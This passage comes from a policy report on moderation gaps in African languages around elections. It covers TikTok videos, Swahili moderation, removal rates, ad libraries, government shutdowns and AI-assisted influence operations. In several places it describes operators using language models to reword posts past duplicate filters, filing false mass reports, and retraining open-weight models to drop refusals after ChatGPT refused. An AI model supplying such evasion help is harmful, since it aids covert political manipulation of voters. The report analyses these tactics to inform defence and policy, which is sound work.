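*From Dance App to Political Mercenary* (Madung, 2022) examined 132 TikTok videos with hateful or misleading political content, which came from 33 accounts and had more than 4 million views in total. Madung found the videos by searching for candidates, parties and ethnic groups, so they don't show what share of Kenya's election videos were hateful or misleading.

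One video, which got over 445,000 views, showed William Ruto at a rally with a caption claiming that he hated Kikuyus and wanted revenge. Another copied the 2017 attack video about a Kenya ruined by Raila Odinga, but replaced Odinga's name with Ruto's. Madung published his study in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The fakes he describes, such as false newspaper covers and a dubbed news bulletin, required only ordinary editing.

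A former TikTok moderator, Gadear Ayed, told Madung that she had reviewed 1,000 videos a day, which allows about 29 seconds per video in an eight-hour shift. She sometimes watched at two or three times normal speed, couldn't check whether a video was real, and at one point had to moderate videos in Hebrew, which she didn't know. TikTok removed several of the Kenyan videos after seeing Madung's findings.

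### Moderators who don't know the language

Swahili has more than 100 million speakers and gets more attention from platforms than most African languages. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on a survey of 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania and interviews with 23 moderators, creators and campaigners. Moderation contractors in Nairobi had hired almost only Kenyans to review Swahili posts from all of East Africa, but the language varies between countries. For example, *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could easily misread a harmless Tanzanian post as abuse.

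A Tanzanian creator told Elswah that they had reported a Facebook account for impersonating a relative, and that nothing happened for a month. After the creator emailed a contact at Meta, the account was gone within two hours, so Meta was able to act quickly in this case once somebody looked.

Other languages get less moderation. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes an Amharic speaker, Bereket Tsegay, who moderated TikTok videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka without understanding them. He usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had. An operator could exploit that habit by filing false reports against an opponent's videos, much as the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed did to dissidents. However, platforms in Africa may be better at spotting false reports than Tsegay's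 account suggests.

TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first three months of 2025 and 592,000 in the next three. These totals don't show how much harmful material stayed up or how many removals were mistakes. Chamisa, who founded a moderation software company and so has an interest in the problem, notes that TikTok would not say which African languages its automated tools cover. *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages, is meant to fix both missed harmful posts and mistaken removals. Its introduction describes regions where platforms leave hate campaigns alone but delete harmless posts because they contain a suspicious word.

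Reporting of harmful posts by outside groups helps only if the groups can keep up with the volume. Africa in Fact, a magazine, reports that a monitoring project used AI to identify more than 550,000 toxic Facebook posts around Kenya's 2022 election but flagged just over 800 posts to platforms. Many of the 550,000 may be false alarms. In Ethiopia in 2021, Facebook removed 15 of the 27 posts that researchers sent it as possible incitement, according to DFRLab's *Influential Ethiopian social media accounts stoke violence along ethnic lines* (2021).

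### The moderators go to court

Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, moderated posts for Meta from 2019 until January 2023, when Sama ended the contract and more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. The moderators sued Sama and Meta over the dismissals, and later added Majorel, Sama's replacement, for refusing to hire them. In September 2024, a Kenyan appeal court ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya.

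In a separate case, relatives of people killed in Ethiopia accuse Facebook of promoting posts that incited violence. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear their claim.

If Meta loses in court, neglecting African moderation will become more expensive, but a company can respond by moving the work to another country. Moderators told Elswah that Meta had moved its operation to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits began, though the company had not confirmed this.

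### What gets removed in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States

The best comparison between countries comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They collected every public tweet from one day in September 2022, had trained native speakers label samples, and checked five months later which tweets had gone. In samples of 30,000 tweets per country, they found:

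| Country | Hateful tweets removed | Scam tweets removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kenya | 6 of 59 (10%) | 19 of 63 (30%) |
| Nigeria | 4 of 51 (8%) | 12 of 33 (36%) |
| United States | 8 of 52 (15%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

The differences for hate speech are too small to be reliable, and Twitter mostly left hateful tweets up everywhere. The gap for scams is much larger, and scams may be a better guide to how a platform treats bulk political posts, since scammers often send many similar messages from many accounts. But several of the American scam tweets may have come from one campaign that Twitter happened to catch, and users may have deleted some of the "removed" tweets themselves. The study also predates most of the changes Elon Musk made after buying the company in October 2022.

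Tonneau and colleagues also simulated what the moderators Twitter reported having could achieve with the best available software. Those moderators could have prevented much of people's exposure to hate in German but very little in Arabic, the main language of Sudan and north Africa. No software tested, including GPT-5.1, could find most hate speech without also flagging many harmless posts, but the software ranked posts well enough to show human moderators where to look first. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is money, though the eight languages they studied didn't include Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, for which the software may well be worse.

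### What has changed since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X already did. African fact-checkers did not immediately lose their partnerships with Meta, but they had good reason to worry about their funding.

User notes may work badly in smaller languages. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters for this, even if their views are varied. The paper's test case is Greek, which has far more resources online than most African languages.

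TikTok announced cuts to its moderation teams in Britain and Germany in 2025 and shifted more of their work to software. Leadership reports that TikTok says it has invested more than $2 billion in safety since 2025 and moderates content in more than 70 languages, including Hausa. Hausa is the main language of northern Nigeria, so its inclusion matters for the country's 2027 election. But the $2 billion is a global figure, and a list of languages doesn't show how many people review content in each one.

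In 2023, Nigeria's electoral commission asked platforms for help against false claims. Meta's support was too limited to handle the spread, according to Mail & Guardian. Before South Africa's 2024 election, a public-interest law centre asked Meta, Google and TikTok for their plans, and all three refused, arguing that the country's information laws did not apply to them. South Africa's electoral commission enlisted the same three companies for the 2026 local elections. Such cooperation can speed up removals, but outsiders can't check it if the companies keep their plans and staffing secret.

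WhatsApp can't read private messages, so it limits forwarding instead. Since 2019, users have been able to forward a message to only five chats at a time, and since 2020, to only one if it has already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said the second limit cut the forwarding of such messages by 70 percent. An operator can avoid both limits by sending the text to each group as a new message. Copying and pasting is enough to reset the forwarding count, so using AI to reword the text each time adds little here. Either way, the operator needs members in each group.

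### Who paid for the ad?

A public ad library lets anyone look up which political ads a platform ran and who paid for them. If a good one had existed in 2017, Kenyans might have learned who was behind The Real Raila without Privacy International having to trace IP addresses.

Political ad libraries cover Africa poorly. Meta has a library and requires political advertisers in South Africa to verify their identity, ITWeb reports. *Google's “election ads” Policy and Ad Library are a failure of transparency*, from the British group Who Targets Me, found that Google's library covered 37 of the world's 195 countries, none in Africa. X's library was so hard to use that a researcher who helped audit it called X's transparency tools "an utter disappointment", according to Nieman Lab (2024). TikTok bans political ads, but parties can pay influencers instead, and no library lists those payments.

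An ad library doesn't stop a platform from running ads it should refuse. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Facebook let Kenyan politicians advertise in the last two days before the 2022 vote, when the law forbids campaigning.

The lack of an ad library matters more if campaigns use AI to write hundreds of versions of an ad. Each voter sees only a few versions, but researchers could use a library to compare them and see whether a party was promising different things to different groups.

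### When does a gap help AI in particular?

Suppose an operator posts 1,000 messages, either as copies or in 1,000 different wordings written by a model. The numbers below are invented to show how AI's advantage depends on the kind of moderation:

| What the platform does | Copies that stay up | Reworded posts that stay up | AI's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Removes identical posts | 200 | 900 | 700 |
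| Also removes accounts that act together | 100 | 100 | 0 |

AI's ability to evade moderation doesn't help on a platform with no moderation, and it helps most on one with a simple filter. If a platform introduces only a filter for identical text in an African country that had no effective moderation, people who post false claims may therefore gain a new reason to use AI, which can reword each post to get past the filter. Fewer false posts would still stay up in total than before.

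Weak moderation can also magnify an advantage that AI has for other reasons, such as lower cost. Suppose a foreign operator can afford 100 posts in Hausa from human writers, or 1,000 from a model. If 90 percent of posts stay up, AI adds 810 posts. If only 20 percent stay up, it adds 180. This is the most plausible form of the argument that gaps in moderating African languages make AI more dangerous in Africa. It applies only to languages that models can write well but platforms cannot yet moderate. The calculation also leaves out how many people read the posts.

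The Rwandan network fits the middle row of the table. Rewording its posts with ChatGPT helped it avoid X's filter, but the posts that OpenAI found still got almost no response. In Ghana, AI material also stayed up and hardly anyone responded. South Africa's mug story, which was made without AI, got little response too. Stronger moderation would have removed some of these posts, but it would have protected few readers.

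People can also reword posts themselves. In Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023), the Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi explains that accounts in a paid campaign need original posts and different IP addresses and locations to avoid looking like bots. Kenya's paid influencers were therefore already getting past this kind of filter in 2022. AI makes the rewording easier, but varying IP addresses and locations involves no writing.

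The Archimedes Group's network is the best evidence that moderation can matter a great deal. The network lost its 2.8 million followers when Facebook removed it. A language model could have rewritten its articles in an afternoon, but replacing the followers would have taken much longer.

Account removal is especially relevant to AI swarms because they depend on identities that last. If a platform removes 20 percent of an operator's fake accounts each month, about 26 of every 100 survive for six months, compared with about 89 if it removes 2 percent. Human operators also benefit from the higher survival rate, but they have to pay people to run the accounts. If AI agents could run them for almost nothing, operators using agents would benefit more from weak moderation. No African case has yet shown agents building a large, genuine following this way.

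### Does alarm about AI distract from algorithms?

Madung has argued that alarm about AI distracts from the algorithms that already determine what people see. His TikTok study supports this, as many of the videos had far more views than their accounts had followers. That suggests TikTok recommended them to people who didn't follow those accounts, though he had no data on what appeared in people's feeds. CcHUB, a Nigerian technology centre, ran its own accounts on X in Kenya, Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda for 75 days. It reports that political posts got a visibility boost of 2.5 to 3.6 times, regardless of what users wanted to see.

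Recommendation algorithms affect how many people see content, and most AI operations have failed to reach many people. If a platform stopped recommending videos about ethnic revenge, fewer people would see them, whether or not they were made with AI. A ban on AI content would not have affected most of Madung's 132 videos.

But the two problems can also combine. An operator with no followers gains little by posting more on a platform that shows people posts mainly from accounts they follow. If the platform recommends videos from strangers, though, every video is another chance of a hit. If each has a 1 percent chance of the algorithm picking it up, 10 videos give the operator about a 10 percent chance of at least one hit, and 300 give about a 95 percent chance. AI could make video cheap enough for the operator to produce 300.

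The hundreds of AI songs praising Ibrahim Traoré may have found their audience this way. But the calculation assumes that the videos succeed or fail independently, and 300 versions of a dull video may all fail. So Madung is right that algorithms deserve more attention than they get, but algorithms are also one of the more plausible ways for AI content produced in bulk to start reaching people.

### Bans by AI companies

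Where platforms don't act, AI companies can close the accounts of people who use their models for influence operations. They can see drafts meant for newspapers, radio or WhatsApp, which no social media moderator would review. OpenAI discovered the invented academic Dr Godsin this way, after African news sites had published articles under his name. Publishing such cases may help more than the bans, because an editor who has read about Dr Godsin can reject the next article under that name.

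Account bans alone are easy to get around. In Rwanda, OpenAI had to ban a second set of accounts after the first. It had acted on a lead from outside researchers, so this backup safeguard depended on somebody noticing the posts. Some of what operators ask for, such as the Company's press summaries, also looks like ordinary office work.

Developers have even less control over open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see the prompts or close an account. Users can also retrain them to stop refusing requests. The campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and it was part of a Chinese effort that ran models locally.

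A ban therefore costs an operator only the difference in value between the banned model and the next best one. If ChatGPT saves a party $2,000 a month in writers' fees and a downloadable model saves $1,800, losing ChatGPT costs the party $200 a month. The difference may be larger in Kinyarwanda or Hausa, if open-weight models write worse in those languages. Bans would then protect speakers of smaller languages for longer, until open-weight models caught up.

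### When governments step in

Governments can force platforms to moderate better, but many also run influence operations. Days before Uganda's election in January 2021, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts linked to the country's information ministry. President Yoweri Museveni's government responded by blocking Facebook and other social media, then shut down most of the internet on the eve of the vote. It restored internet access about five days later but kept Facebook blocked for years.

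Ugandans lost access to Facebook after the company did what critics of its moderation in Africa ask for. The loss hurt the opposition more than the government, which still had state radio, officials and the police. A platform that expects the same response elsewhere may leave a ruling party's fake accounts alone. Nigeria's government gave platforms another warning in June 2021, when it suspended Twitter for seven months after the company deleted a post by President Buhari.

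*Digital Threats to Elections* (Watson and Habte, 2024) cites a count of 17 internet shutdowns in nine African countries in 2023, including four each in Ethiopia and Senegal. Many took place around elections. Tanzania shut down its internet on election day in October 2025, and Uganda did so again before its vote in January 2026.

A shutdown stops chatbots and fake accounts from reaching voters, but it also blocks fact-checks, news from opposition areas and photographs of local results when a false result could do most harm. Watson and Habte note that governments have cited disinformation to justify shutdowns and harsh speech laws. Fear of deepfakes gives them another excuse. Exaggerating what AI can do may therefore harm an election even if AI changes no votes.

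Milder measures have had mixed results. In July 2022, a Kenyan commission that polices hate speech threatened to suspend Facebook after the Global Witness test, but ministers refused to shut the platform down. Nigeria's consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over how it handled personal data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Meta then threatened to withdraw from Nigeria, according to CIPESA's *Platform Governance in Africa*. A smaller country would have less power to resist such a threat.

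Laws that require disclosure are safer than laws that let ministers choose which posts to remove. A government could make platforms publish an ad library and the number of moderators they employ for each language, without gaining power over what people post. Several African countries could pass the same rule together, which would make it harder for a company to punish one of them by leaving.
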